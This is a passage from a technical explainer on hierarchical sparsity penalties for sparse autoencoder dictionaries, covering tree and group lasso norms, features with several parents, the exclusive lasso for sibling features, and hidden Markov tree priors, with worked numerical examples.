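Large groups create a different problem, because noise adds up across coefficients and a group can pass the threshold through size alone. Under the L2 norm, Yuan and Lin compensate by weighting each group by √|g|. For L∞, Zhao and colleagues propose a correction that amounts to a weight of |g|, although their experiments suggested that correcting for size had little effect on which groups entered the model.

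In a tree, weighting groups by √|g| can overcorrect, because the leaves' own groups already remove many small coefficients and so keep much of the noise out of the parent's group. If "starts with S" had 4,000 children, its group would have about 63 times the weight of a leaf, although only a few of those children would be active on any one token. For such a family, equal weights are a better starting point, along with checking whether the parent is active on known examples.

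The latent version needs weights that increase with depth. Obozinski and colleagues show that if a group lies inside a larger one whose weight is no higher, the smaller group is redundant. With equal weights on ancestor groups, the penalty would always add a more specific atom, so a code with only "animal" active would practically never occur in noisy data. A weight of √k for a group of k atoms avoids this on a chain, and in the earlier example it gives (2, 2, 2). Weights can also be too high. The penalty never uses a group if other groups together cover it and its squared weight exceeds the sum of their squared weights.

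### What the user must supply

All these penalties need the groups or the tree to be specified in advance. Kim and Xing get their tree either from experts or from a clustering algorithm run beforehand. With a fixed dictionary, the user must specify which atom is the parent of which. If the dictionary is also learned, the user supplies only the shape of the tree, and training determines which feature goes at each node. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues use this approach, so they fix the number of levels and the number of children per node before they know which features the data contain.

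The user cannot judge whether a tree is right from the value of its penalty. With weights of 1, the tree norm of a code is at least its L1 penalty, because each group's norm is at least the absolute value of its top node's coefficient. A flat list, in which every atom is a root, has a norm equal to the L1 penalty, so no other tree can have a lower one for the same code.

Good predictions don't prove that the chosen structure is correct. Zhao and colleagues simulated regressions with 80 observations and 100 predictors in ten true groups, and estimated the groups by clustering. The average model error was 1.86 with the L1 penalty and 1.05 with a group lasso on ten clusters. It was 1.03 with five clusters and 1.16 with fifteen. The group lasso kept most of its improvement over L1 even when the number of groups was badly wrong.

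## When a feature has more than one parent

The tree norm gives each atom at most one parent, but some features have several. A guide dog is both a dog and a working animal. Neither parent contains the other, since pet poodles do not work and police horses are not dogs. Color and shape cause a different problem. Any color can occur with any shape, so neither attribute belongs under the other.

### Taxonomies with several parents

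In WordNet, a database that links English noun meanings to more general ones, many meanings have more than one parent. *YOLO9000* (2016), a paper on object detection, gives the example of "dog", which WordNet places under both "canine" and "domestic animal". According to *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025), WordNet 3.1 has 82,192 noun meanings and 84,505 links between them. A tree of that size would have 82,191 links, so at most 2,314 meanings, or 2.8%, have more than one parent. But the meanings below these also have more than one route to the root. Every breed of dog, for example, inherits both routes from "dog".

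Researchers who need a tree have to drop the extra links, and they use different rules to decide which to keep. *YOLO9000* adds the path that needs the fewest new links, so the result depends on what is already in the tree. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) keeps the longest path to the root, and *Integrating Propositional and Relational Label Side Information for Hierarchical Zero-Shot Image Classification* (2019) uses a spanning-tree algorithm.

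The rule for choosing between paths can change what a feature implies. In *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020), "greyhound" has one path through "hound", "hunting dog" and "dog", and another that goes from "racer" directly to "animal". The longest-path rule keeps "dog" as an ancestor of "greyhound", whereas a shortest-path rule would drop it.

The links between a feature and its parents can also differ in meaning. Ronald Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogs the meanings of "is-a" links in semantic networks, which represent knowledge as graphs of concepts. An "is-a" link can mean that one concept is a subset of another, is a kind of it or resembles a prototype. Brachman suggested breaking "is-a" into its components and building representation languages from those. A hierarchical penalty uses only one component, the rule that the parent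 is active whenever the child is. "Guide dog" meets this rule for both of its parents, even though "dog" describes what kind of animal it is and "working animal" describes its job.

### Colors and shapes

WordNet also lacks many attributes that cut across its branches. *NBDT* (2020), a paper on decision trees for image classification, notes that pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and that fish and boats are both aquatic.

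Suppose every object has one of five colors and one of four shapes, and each color and shape has its own direction. The nine directions are orthogonal with length 1. The vector for a blue square is then b + s, the sum of the directions for blue and square. In a classification tree, each object follows a single path from the root, so the tree must split by one attribute first and repeat the other under every branch.

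| Dictionary | Number of atoms | Active atoms for a blue square | Penalty for a blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sets | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 | 2 (L1) |
| Color-first tree | 5 + 5 × 4 = 25 | 2 | 2 (L∞ tree norm) |
| Shape-first tree | 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 | 2 | 2 (L∞ tree norm) |
| One atom per combination | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 1.41 (L1) |

The color-first tree has five atoms for "square", one under each color. If the colors are equally common, each of these atoms is trained on only a fifth of the squares. A researcher who wants to detect squares has to find and combine all five, as with feature splitting. Adding three textures as a third level would raise the total to 85 atoms, compared with 12 if color, shape and texture each had an independent set.

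The copies also make the code ambiguous. If all five "square" atoms point in the same direction, the spark of the dictionary is 2, and an ordinary sparsity penalty is the same whichever copy is used for a blue square. The tree norm favors the copy under "blue", because using the one under "red" would raise the norm's L∞ version from 2 to 3. However, it does not favor the color-first tree over the shape-first tree, so that choice is a convention.

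The copying can be avoided because the tree norm allows siblings to be active together, so an object can follow several paths. Colors and shapes can then form separate branches, with nine atoms in total. Separate branches stop working when an atom depends on both attributes. If blue squares are parking signs with an extra direction r, their vector is b + s + r, and the atom for r must have both "blue" and "square" as parents.

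### Composed atoms in toy experiments

An ordinary SAE may not find separate colors and shapes, because one atom for "blue square" has a lower L1 penalty than separate atoms for "blue" and "square". In one set of toy experiments, researchers trained a small network to store four features, two colors and two shapes, in two dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. Every data point had one color and one shape. The network placed the two colors at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other.

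When the color and shape in a data point always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions such as "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". Only one of five SAEs learned any of the original features. Penalizing similarity between atoms did not help.

Critics objected that the SAEs had made no mistake. With tied strengths, all the data lie on the two diagonals, and four features such as "blue square" could have produced the same points. Recovering the original axes therefore requires an assumption from outside the data.

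The objection is weaker when the two strengths vary independently. The points then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes, so the data contain evidence of those axes. Yet the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty helps explain this, because when both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 with atoms along the original axes and about 0.94 with atoms along the diagonals.

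Data points with only one attribute favor the original axes, because the diagonal dictionary needs two atoms to represent a color on its own. By the same calculation, the original axes have the lower average penalty once such points make up more than about 22% of the data. When the researchers raised the share to 75%, the SAEs found the original features more often but still not reliably. So the penalty was not the only cause, and training must also have stopped short of the best solution.

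### Requiring all parents or only one

Statisticians face a similar choice when they fit regressions that include products of variables. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, describe two rules. Strong hierarchy, or strong heredity, allows a product only if both of its variables also have terms of their own. Weak hierarchy, or weak heredity, requires this of at least one of them. For the atoms "dog", "working animal" and "guide dog", the rules allow these supports:

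| Rule for "guide dog" | Atoms that can be active with it | Supports allowed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No parent | Any | 8 |
| Weak heredity | "Dog", "working animal" or both | 7 |
| Tree, with "dog" as the parent | "Dog", with or without "working animal" | 6 |
| Strong heredity | Both | 5 |

One argument for strong heredity in regression is that the zero point of a variable is usually arbitrary, and adding a constant to one variable in a product adds a multiple of the other variable. This argument does not apply to dictionaries, where a coefficient of zero means the feature is absent.

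Another argument for strong heredity is that it reuses variables. When Bien and colleagues classified olive oils by their fatty acids, models with five nonzero coefficients needed four measured acids on average under strong heredity and six without it. A code that reuses a few general atoms should likewise be easier to read.

For a dictionary, the right rule depends on whether the child implies all of its parents. "Guide dog" implies both of its parents, so strong heredity fits. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "racket", which can belong to tennis or to squash. Weak heredity suits such a feature, though strictly speaking neither sport is a parent, because each sport can be absent when a racket appears.

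To represent several parents, the tree becomes a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which an atom may have any number of parents but no atom is its own ancestor. Yan and Bien show that both the group lasso and the latent group lasso can impose strong heredity on a DAG:

- The group lasso uses {dog, guide dog}, {working animal, guide dog} and {guide dog}. Setting either parent's group to zero also removes "guide dog".
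- The latent group lasso uses {dog}, {working animal} and {dog, working animal, guide dog}. Activating "guide dog" requires the last group, which brings in both parents.

The two penalties allow the same five supports. With L2 norms, an extra parent makes the group lasso shrink the child more, just as extra depth does.

The overlapping group lasso cannot impose weak heredity. If it allows two supports, it must also allow their intersection, and the intersection of {dog, guide dog} and {working animal, guide dog} is {guide dog}, which weak heredity forbids. The latent group lasso can impose weak heredity with the groups {dog}, {working animal}, {dog, guide dog} and {working animal, guide dog}, because their unions are exactly the seven allowed supports.

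Bien and colleagues use constraints instead of groups. For strong heredity, they limit the total size of the product coefficients that involve a variable to the size of that variable's own coefficient. For weak heredity, they split each product coefficient into two parts and count one part toward each variable's limit. These limits are not convex when coefficients can have either sign, so the method relaxes them. SAE coefficients don't need the relaxation because they are never negative. If d, w and g are the coefficients of "dog", "working animal" and "guide dog", then g ≤ d and g ≤ w impose strong heredity, while g ≤ d + w imposes weak heredity.

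Leaving out a true parent encourages absorption. Suppose the vector for a guide dog is the sum of three orthogonal directions of length 1, one per feature, and the tree places "guide dog" only under "dog". With weights of 1, the L∞ tree norm is 3 when each atom matches one feature. It falls to 2.73 if the "guide dog" atom takes on 0.58 of the "working animal" direction, so the penalty favors partial absorption of the missing parent. If the penalty includes both parents, the same change raises the norm from 3 to 3.46. As in a tree, the protection from including both parents weakens when their coefficients are much larger than the child's.

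### An ambiguous parent

A DAG lets a feature have several parents, but someone still has to decide which candidate parents are real. Grandien and colleagues give a difficult example from an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. In the hierarchy they extracted for their evaluation, the children of a general "pool" latent are swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. They attribute this grouping to CLIP's language training, which places visually different things close together because they share a word.

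Swimming pools and fishing ponds could also belong under "water", and billiards under "games". If the dictionary has atoms for these categories too, a tree can place each feature under either the category of what the image shows or the word that describes it, but not both. Both parents may be real features of CLIP, even though only the category reflects a similarity between the objects. Activations alone do not distinguish the two, because a latent for an ambiguous word is active with all of its "children", just as a latent for a shared property would be.

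Multiple parents also seem to be more common in SAEs than in WordNet. For an ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found an average of 3,011 links among 2,120 latents, at least 892 more than a tree could have. For the type of SAE that produced the "pool" example, they found 6,170 links among 3,341 latents. These counts probably overstate the number of real parents, because the links come from co-activation and some join features that only happen to occur together.

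### The case for a tree

A tree is still useful in practice because it rules out many supports that a flat list would allow. The 25 atoms of the color-first dictionary form 300 pairs, and the tree allows only 30 of them as complete supports. Strong heredity can rule out even more, but it requires the user to know every parent. If the structure is unknown, limiting the search to trees also means there are fewer structures to consider. Five features can form 1,296 trees or sets of trees, compared with 4,231 DAGs without redundant links.

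A tree also requires less computation. Yan and Bien note that for a tree, the group lasso's shrinkage step takes a single pass from children to parents, in time proportional to the number of coefficients. A general DAG usually requires repeated passes, although network-flow algorithms can handle the L∞ version. For the latent group lasso, Yan and Bien know of an exact method that finishes in a finite number of steps only when the hierarchy is a chain or a set of separate chains.

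The output is also easier to read, because each feature appears once and has one path to the root. Forcing real categories into a tree can reduce accuracy only slightly. *YOLO9000* added 369 broader categories and a tree based on WordNet to an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 71.9%. When the new classifier was unsure of a dog's breed, it could still predict "dog" with high confidence. But it learned from labeled images, so the result does not show whether an unsupervised dictionary would preserve a parent that the tree leaves out.

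Language models also show tree-like structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that the main directions of variation in Gemma 2B's word vectors separate broad WordNet branches first and finer ones later. Nava and Wyart gave each word a single parent and removed ambiguous words before the test, so the test could not show how the model represents a word like "pool".

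If only a few features in a dictionary are known to have more than one parent, the user can start with a tree and add the extra parents. With the group lasso, this means adding "guide dog" and its descendants to the groups for "working animal" and its ancestors. The penalty remains convex, but the shrinkage step is no longer guaranteed to finish in one pass.

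## Penalties for siblings that exclude each other

A tree norm allows "labrador" and "poodle" to be active together, although few animals are both. Once "dog" is active, the norm adds the same penalty for activating "poodle" whether or not "labrador" is active. A penalty for exclusive siblings increases more for the second active breed than for the first.

### The exclusive lasso

Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, introduced such a penalty and tested it on sorting documents into categories. It is

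Ω(α) = Σ_g (Σ_{j in g} |α_j|)²,

where each group g is here a set of siblings. The group lasso uses an L2 norm inside each group and adds up the results. The exclusive lasso uses an L1 norm inside each group and adds up the squares. A feature with two parents, such as "guide dog", belongs to two sets of siblings, and Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via ℓ₁,₂-norm*, extended the penalty to overlapping groups.

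For two siblings, the square expands to α₁² + α₂² + 2|α₁||α₂|, and the last term is positive only if both are active. With the penalty multiplied by λ/2, increasing the absolute value of any coefficient raises the penalty at a rate of λ times the sum of the absolute values in its group. A large "labrador" coefficient therefore makes the penalty rise faster as "poodle" becomes more active, so the two compete. Under the L1 penalty, the rate is always λ.

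### The calculation for one group

Suppose the atoms are orthogonal with length 1, and let u be the best code without a penalty. The penalized code v for one group minimizes

½‖v − u‖² + (λ/2)‖v‖₁².

This is called the proximal step, and algorithms for general dictionaries repeat it many times. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Highly Efficient Algorithm for Solving Exclusive Lasso Problems*, give an exact solution:

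1. Sort the absolute values of the inputs from largest to smallest.
2. For each i, add up the i largest and divide the sum by 1 + λi.
3. Let T be the largest of these quotients. It equals the sum of the absolute values in the solution.
4. Move every input toward zero by λT, stopping at zero.

For the inputs (3, 2), the steps give:

| λ | 3/(1 + λ) | 5/(1 + 2λ) | T | Reduction λT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
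| 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | (1.33, 0.33) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 2.25 | (0.75, 0) |

The weaker of two siblings stays nonzero only if its input is more than λ/(1 + λ) times the stronger one's. This fraction is one half at λ = 1 and three quarters at λ = 3. Doubling both inputs doubles both results, so only the ratio of the inputs determines whether the weaker sibling stays nonzero.

The slowest part of the step is the sorting, so the step is practical for large groups. But implementations need checking, because Lin and colleagues found errors in two earlier published formulas. For the inputs (1, 0.5) and λ = 2, one of them returns (0, 0) instead of the correct (0.33, 0).

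### One active member in every family

The exclusive lasso sets a nonzero input to zero only if a sibling has a larger one. It shrinks the inputs (0.1, 0) to (0.1/(1 + λ), 0), so the first coefficient is 0.05 at λ = 1, 0.025 at λ = 3 and still 0.001 at λ = 99. The penalty's slope with respect to a coefficient's magnitude is λ times the group's total magnitude, which is zero when the whole group is inactive. Any improvement in the reconstruction, however small, is then enough to activate an atom. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ at the origin, so it removes the 0.1 input once λ reaches 0.1.

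In *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties*, Obozinski and Bach (2012) trace this behavior to the constraint behind the penalty. They prove that the norm form of the exclusive lasso, the square root of Ω, is the tightest convex relaxation of a constraint that allows at most one active member per group. This constraint penalizes a thousand active groups no more than one, so it does not push whole groups to zero.

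In a dictionary of hierarchical features, this behavior is wrong whenever the parent is absent. On a token about cars, noise would activate some breed of dog, along with a member of nearly every other family. It helps a little that SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so a family stays inactive if none of its inputs is positive. But if the inputs are independent noise centered on zero, a family of two stays inactive on only a quarter of tokens, and a family of ten on about 0.1%.

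The exclusive lasso therefore has to be combined with a penalty that keeps children inactive when their parent is inactive. The tree norm can do this, and the sum of the two penalties is still convex. Since the exclusive term has zero gradient at the origin, adding it does not change which inputs leave the whole family inactive. The table uses "dog", "labrador" and "poodle", in that order. The tree norm is L∞ with all weights equal to 1, and the exclusive term applies only to the two breeds, with λ = 1.

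| Penalty | Labrador, input (4, 3, 1.5) | Noise, input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree norm | (3, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Exclusive lasso | (4, 1.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.1, 0) |
| Both | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Only the combination gives the right support in both cases. It also shrinks the "labrador" coefficient from 3 to 1, so recomputing the coefficients without a penalty is worthwhile once the support is known.

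### What the guarantees assume

The statistical results on the exclusive lasso concern regressions with known variables, which correspond to finding the code when the dictionary is known. Campbell and Allen (2015), in *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, prove that its predictions become accurate as the number of observations n grows. Their bound on the average prediction error for the observed data is proportional to

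(K + G) √(log(2p)/n),

where p is the number of variables, G is the number of groups and K limits the size of the penalty. In a coding problem, n is only the number of entries in one activation vector, so the bound says little about a dictionary with thousands of families.

A model can predict accurately with the wrong support. In *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*, Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021) prove that the exclusive group lasso also finds the correct support and signs with probability approaching 1, provided that the variables are not too strongly correlated and the number of groups grows more slowly than n. They also assume that every group has active members, in roughly balanced numbers. A hierarchy of features violates this assumption on almost every token, because most parents are absent.

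The assumption does hold in Campbell and Allen's own application, nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, where each molecule produces a known pattern whose position shifts slightly from sample to sample. They built a dictionary of 33 molecules at 11 positions each and grouped the entries by molecule. In their simulated samples, every molecule was present at exactly one position, so keeping one member per group was correct.

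The exclusive lasso's advantage over the L1 penalty depends on how correlated the variables are. Campbell and Allen simulated 100 observations of 100 variables in five groups, with one true variable per group. They compared versions of both methods that keep only the largest coefficient in each group. With strong correlations within and between groups, the exclusive lasso found 3.8 of the five true variables on average, and the L1 penalty found 1.8. With moderate correlations, the averages were 4.9 and 4.7. Gregoratti and colleagues used independently drawn variables and found the exclusive lasso at least as good as the L1 penalty. They had not expected a major gain, because allowing only a few active members per group is hardly more restrictive than sparsity alone.

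### Other ways to select one child

The square terms in the exclusive lasso shrink even a sibling that is active alone. Dropping them leaves only the products |α_i||α_j|, so the penalty is zero when only one sibling is active. With a penalty of λ|α₁||α₂| and λ = 1, the inputs (3, 2) give (3, 0), so the sibling that stays active is not shrunk.

However, this penalty is not convex. It is zero at the codes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but λ at their midpoint, (1, 1). At λ = 2, (0, 2) is a local minimum for the inputs (3, 2), although (3, 0) has a lower objective value, so an algorithm that starts with the wrong breed may keep it. *ℓ₁² − ηℓ₂² regularization for sparse recovery* (2025) studies a family of penalties that reduces to the pairwise products at η = 1. Its convergence theorem guarantees only stationary points, which may not be the best solutions.

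Gregor, Szlam and LeCun, in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, used product penalties to learn a tree-shaped dictionary of image patches. Their penalty was zero between an atom and its ancestors or descendants, and otherwise grew with the number of links between the two atoms in the tree. Filters near the root captured coarse patterns, and filters further down refined them. With the heaviest penalty, the average objective value of the codes was 21.67, compared with 20.58 for an exhaustive search over the branches, so the local solutions were reasonably good. However, the penalty does not require an atom's parent to be active when the atom is.

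An SAE can also select one child directly. A TopK rule with k = 1 inside each family turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), but it leaves (0.1, 0) unchanged, so it needs a gate, as the exclusive lasso does. A softmax, which converts inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, gives about 0.73 and 0.27 for (3, 2), and 0.52 and 0.48 for (0.1, 0). Multiplying these weights by the parent's coefficient provides the gate. The breeds' coefficients then always add up to the full "dog" coefficient, even for a dog of another breed, unless the softmax includes a "no breed" option.

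A categorical hidden variable builds in that option. It exists only when the parent is active and takes exactly one value, such as "no breed", "labrador" or "poodle". With the proportions used earlier, these three values have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 given a dog. The variable rules out two breeds at once instead of only penalizing them. The drawback is computation, because ten active families with ten children each have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, joint settings. If atoms from different families overlap, the best setting for one family depends on the others.

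### Exclusivity does not rule out absorption

An exclusivity penalty does rule out some wrong dictionaries. For instance, replacing c₁ and c₂ with their normalized sum and difference would make every labrador activate two siblings. But the L1 penalty already disfavors this dictionary, and the L1 penalty leads to absorption because it favors mutually exclusive categories.

Requiring siblings to have exclusive supports does not determine the amount of absorption. The atoms p, c₁ + δp and c₂ + δp give the intended dictionary at δ = 0 and the absorbed one at δ = 1, and no dictionary in this range requires two breeds to be active at once. The parent–child rule also holds for any δ below 1.

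The exclusive lasso can still rank these dictionaries, but only through the size of the coefficients. The ranking depends on where the parent goes. The table shows Ω for the labrador vector p + c₁, with all atoms scaled to length 1:

| Treatment of "dog" | Intended (δ = 0) | Halfway (δ = 0.5) | Absorbed (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| A group of its own | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
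| Same group as the breeds | 4 | 2.62 | 2 |

If the parent has its own group, the intended and absorbed dictionaries incur the same penalty, and a mixture of the two incurs a lower one. Putting the parent in its children's group favors the absorbed dictionary. Leaving the parent unpenalized favors the intended dictionary, but then nothing makes the parent atom represent dogs. When Gregor and colleagues exempted one atom from all penalties, it learned the average brightness of the image patches, the strongest component in the data.

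Adding the exclusive term to the tree norm reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it. For a labrador with a strong parent component, 2p + c₁, the L∞ tree norm alone is lowest at δ = 0.75. Adding an exclusive term on the breeds with λ = 1 moves the minimum to about 0.53. No value of λ moves it to zero, because near δ = 0 the penalty on the parent falls in proportion to δ, while the penalty on the child rises only in proportion to δ².

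A different requirement is needed to make parent latents represent something themselves instead of merely switching on their children. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) encourages this in an SAE with top-level and low-level latents by also penalizing the reconstruction error of the top level alone.

### Siblings that occur together

Some siblings can occur together, as when an article covers both tennis and football, two children of "sport". The exclusive lasso keeps both topics if they are about equally strong. At λ = 1 it turns (3, 3) into (1, 1), whereas a product penalty with λ above 1 keeps only one topic, chosen arbitrarily. A minor topic is more likely to be dropped, since the exclusive lasso, also at λ = 1, turns (3, 1) into (1.5, 0).

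In a second simulation, Campbell and Allen gave two of the five groups two true variables each, for a total of seven. With strong correlations, the exclusive lasso found 6.8 of them and added 6.3 false ones, while the L1 penalty found 6.9 and added 9.4. So mild competition did little harm when some siblings were active together.

Articles with two active sibling topics also help show whether the child atoms have absorbed their parent's direction. If an article's vector is p + c₁ + c₂, with "sport" counted once, the intended atoms reconstruct it exactly. The absorbed atoms p + c₁ and p + c₂ together contain p twice, so without negative coefficients their smallest possible squared error is ⅓. This evidence disappears if each active child contributes its own copy of the parent's direction, because the vector is then 2p + c₁ + c₂, which the absorbed atoms reconstruct exactly with one fewer active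 atom. A strong exclusivity penalty on topics would discourage the codes that can distinguish the two dictionaries.

The strength of the penalty should therefore vary by family, with little or none for topics. Gregor and colleagues propose learning it from the data. Their method gives each atom a fixed total amount of inhibition and shifts it away from pairs that are often active together, so tennis and football would no longer inhibit each other. But the method adapts only to the current dictionary. In an absorbed dictionary, "dog" and "labrador" are never active together, so the method can place inhibition between parent and child without increasing the penalty, which would reinforce the absorption.

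## Probabilistic tree priors

The penalties in the previous sections give a single code for each data point. A probabilistic prior instead assigns a probability to every possible support, and combining it with a data point gives the probability that each atom is active. It can also make "every labrador is a dog" very likely instead of certain, which helps when atoms only roughly match their features.

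Suppose "dog" is active with probability 0.1, and "labrador" is active with probability 0.5 if "dog" is active and 0.01 if it is not. The probability that "labrador" is active is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. Seeing that "labrador" is active raises the probability that "dog" is active from 0.1 to 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85.

The negative logarithm of a prior probability acts as a penalty. The table compares this tree prior with one that has the same overall rates but treats the two atoms as independent.

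| Active atoms | Tree prior | Penalty | Independent prior | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.891 | 0.12 | 0.847 | 0.17 |
| Dog only | 0.050 | 3.00 | 0.094 | 2.36 |
| Dog and labrador | 0.050 | 3.00 | 0.006 | 5.13 |
| Labrador only | 0.009 | 4.71 | 0.053 | 2.94 |

For a labrador, the independent prior favors leaving "dog" inactive, as the L1 penalty does. The tree prior favors activating both atoms unless the data favor "labrador" alone by a factor of more than 5.6.

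### The hidden Markov tree

Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk developed this kind of prior for signals in *Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models* (1998). Their atoms are wavelets, short wave-shaped patterns at different positions and scales. Each wavelet's region contains the regions of two finer wavelets, or four in an image, so the tree is known in advance. A sharp edge produces large coefficients at many scales, and these form a chain down the tree.

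In a hidden Markov tree, each coefficient has a hidden state, "small" or "large". Its value comes from a zero-mean Gaussian with a higher variance in the large state. Each state depends on the parent's state through transition probabilities like the 0.5 and 0.01 above. Kivinen, Sudderth and Jordan later replaced the two states with a set of clusters whose number adapts to the data.

The states are hidden, so Crouse and colleagues fit the model by expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between computing the probabilities of the states under the current parameters and updating the parameters from those probabilities. A tree with n nodes has 2ⁿ combinations of states, but two passes through the tree give the exact probabilities in time proportional to n.

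*Computational methods for hidden Markov tree models* (Durand, Goncalvès and Guédon, 2004) writes out both passes. In the example below, "poodle" has the same transition probabilities as "labrador", and "active" stands for the large state. The observed coefficient of "dog" is twice as probable if "dog" is active as if it is inactive. This likelihood ratio is 20 for "labrador" and ½ for "poodle".

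1. The upward pass starts with the children and measures how well each child's coefficient fits each state of the parent. For "labrador", the result is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 if "dog" is active and 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.19 if it is not. For "poodle", the results are 0.75 and 0.995.
2. At the parent, the pass multiplies these numbers by the parent's own likelihood and prior probability. This gives 0.1 × 2 × 10.5 × 0.75 = 1.575 for an active "dog" and 0.9 × 1 × 1.19 × 0.995 = 1.066 for an inactive one. The probability of "dog" is therefore 1.575/2.641 = 0.60.
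3. The downward pass updates the children. "Labrador" has a probability of 10/10.5 = 0.95 if "dog" is active and 0.2/1.19 = 0.17 if it is not. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two cases gives 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.17 = 0.64.

| Atom | Likelihood ratio | Probability from its own coefficient | Probability from the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Labrador | 20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
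| Poodle | ½ | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The parent's probability rises most, because strong evidence for a child is also evidence for the parent. The probability of "poodle" also rises, even though its own coefficient is evidence against it. Siblings are independent once the parent's state is known, so evidence for one breed makes "dog" more likely, which in turn makes the other breeds more likely. If siblings are mutually exclusive, a categorical variable with a "no breed" option is a better model.

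With the same numbers, the support is uncertain. The probability is 38% that only "dog" and "labrador" are active, 33% that no atoms are, 19% that all three are, and 7% that only "labrador" is. A convex penalty would return one code without indicating that an empty support was almost as likely.

EM updates a transition probability by summing, over all the data, the probability that parent and child are both active (here 0.57), then dividing by the summed probability that the parent is active. Crouse, Baraniuk and Nowak, in *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet-Markov Models*, note that EM reaches only a local maximum of the likelihood, and they recommend several independent observations of the whole tree for reliable estimates. When they have only one signal, they share parameters among coefficients that they assume to be similar. A language model provides more observations, since every token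 gives another one of the whole tree.

A direct implementation of the passes fails on large trees because it multiplies many small probabilities. For example, 0.1^400 is too small to represent in double precision. Durand and colleagues avoid this by working with conditional probabilities throughout, which takes about 50% more computation.

### What the denoising results measure

To denoise a coefficient, the best estimate in each state is the noisy value multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from the signal. The final estimate is the average of these estimates, weighted by the state probabilities. This shrinks small coefficients almost to zero and changes large ones little.

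Crouse and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on "Blocks", a standard signal made of flat steps, with 1,024 samples and noise with occasional large spikes. The mean squared error was 8.0 before denoising, 6.3 with SureShrink, a leading method at the time, and 1.9 with their method. This experiment treated the signal's coefficients as independent, and the improvement came from a better model of the noise, so it is not evidence that the tree prior helps.

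### Spike-and-slab priors

A hidden Markov tree can treat each coefficient as a separate noisy observation because the wavelets are orthogonal. With more atoms than dimensions, the evidence for one atom depends on which others are active. The same difficulty arises in compressive sensing, which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. In 2009 He and Carin applied a tree-structured spike-and-slab prior to this problem:

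p(αⱼ | sⱼ) = sⱼ N(αⱼ; 0, τ²) + (1 − sⱼ) δ(αⱼ).

The state sⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. An inactive coefficient is exactly zero (the "spike" δ), and an active coefficient is drawn from a Gaussian with variance τ² (the "slab"). The states follow the same parent–child probabilities as in a hidden Markov tree.

A Gaussian slab needs to be changed for SAE codes because it allows negative coefficients and its density peaks at zero, which means an "active" parent can still have a negligible coefficient. A slab limited to positive values and centered well above zero would avoid both problems.

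Computing the exact posterior distribution requires a sum over all supports, which is infeasible for large dictionaries. Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), instead draws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. If "labrador" is active and "poodle" is not, the prior odds of "dog" are (1/9) × (0.5/0.01) × (0.5/0.99) = 2.8. The sampler multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio from the data and draws a new state for "dog". After many rounds, the share of samples with an active "dog" estimates its probability. If the prior forbids children without parents, the sampler can't switch off "dog" until it has switched off every breed, so changing one variable at a time explores the supports slowly.

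Variational inference approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it as closely as possible, often one that treats groups of variables as independent. It is usually faster than sampling but can misestimate the uncertainty.

*Compressive Imaging using Approximate Message Passing and a Markov-Tree Prior* (Som and Schniter, 2011) alternates between two calculations. Approximate message passing (AMP) uses the measurements and the current activation probabilities to estimate the evidence for each coefficient. An upward and a downward pass through the tree then use this evidence to revise the probabilities. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

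### Gains in reconstruction

Som and Schniter compared these methods on 591 images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each method had to recover 16,384 coefficients from 5,000 noiseless measurements. The errors below are in decibels (dB), where a reduction of 3 dB halves the squared error.

| Method | Tree | Error (dB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP, two Gaussians | Probabilistic | −20.74 | 51 |
| AMP, spike-and-slab | Probabilistic | −20.49 | 51 |
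| MCMC | Probabilistic | −20.10 | 742 |
| Variational inference | Probabilistic | −19.04 | 107 |
| L1 penalty | None | −18.06 | 536 |
| AMP, spike-and-slab | None | −17.84 | 68 |
| Greedy search | Strict | −17.45 | 117 |
| Greedy search | None | −16.90 | 25 |
| Reweighted L1 penalty | Probabilistic | −14.37 | 363 |

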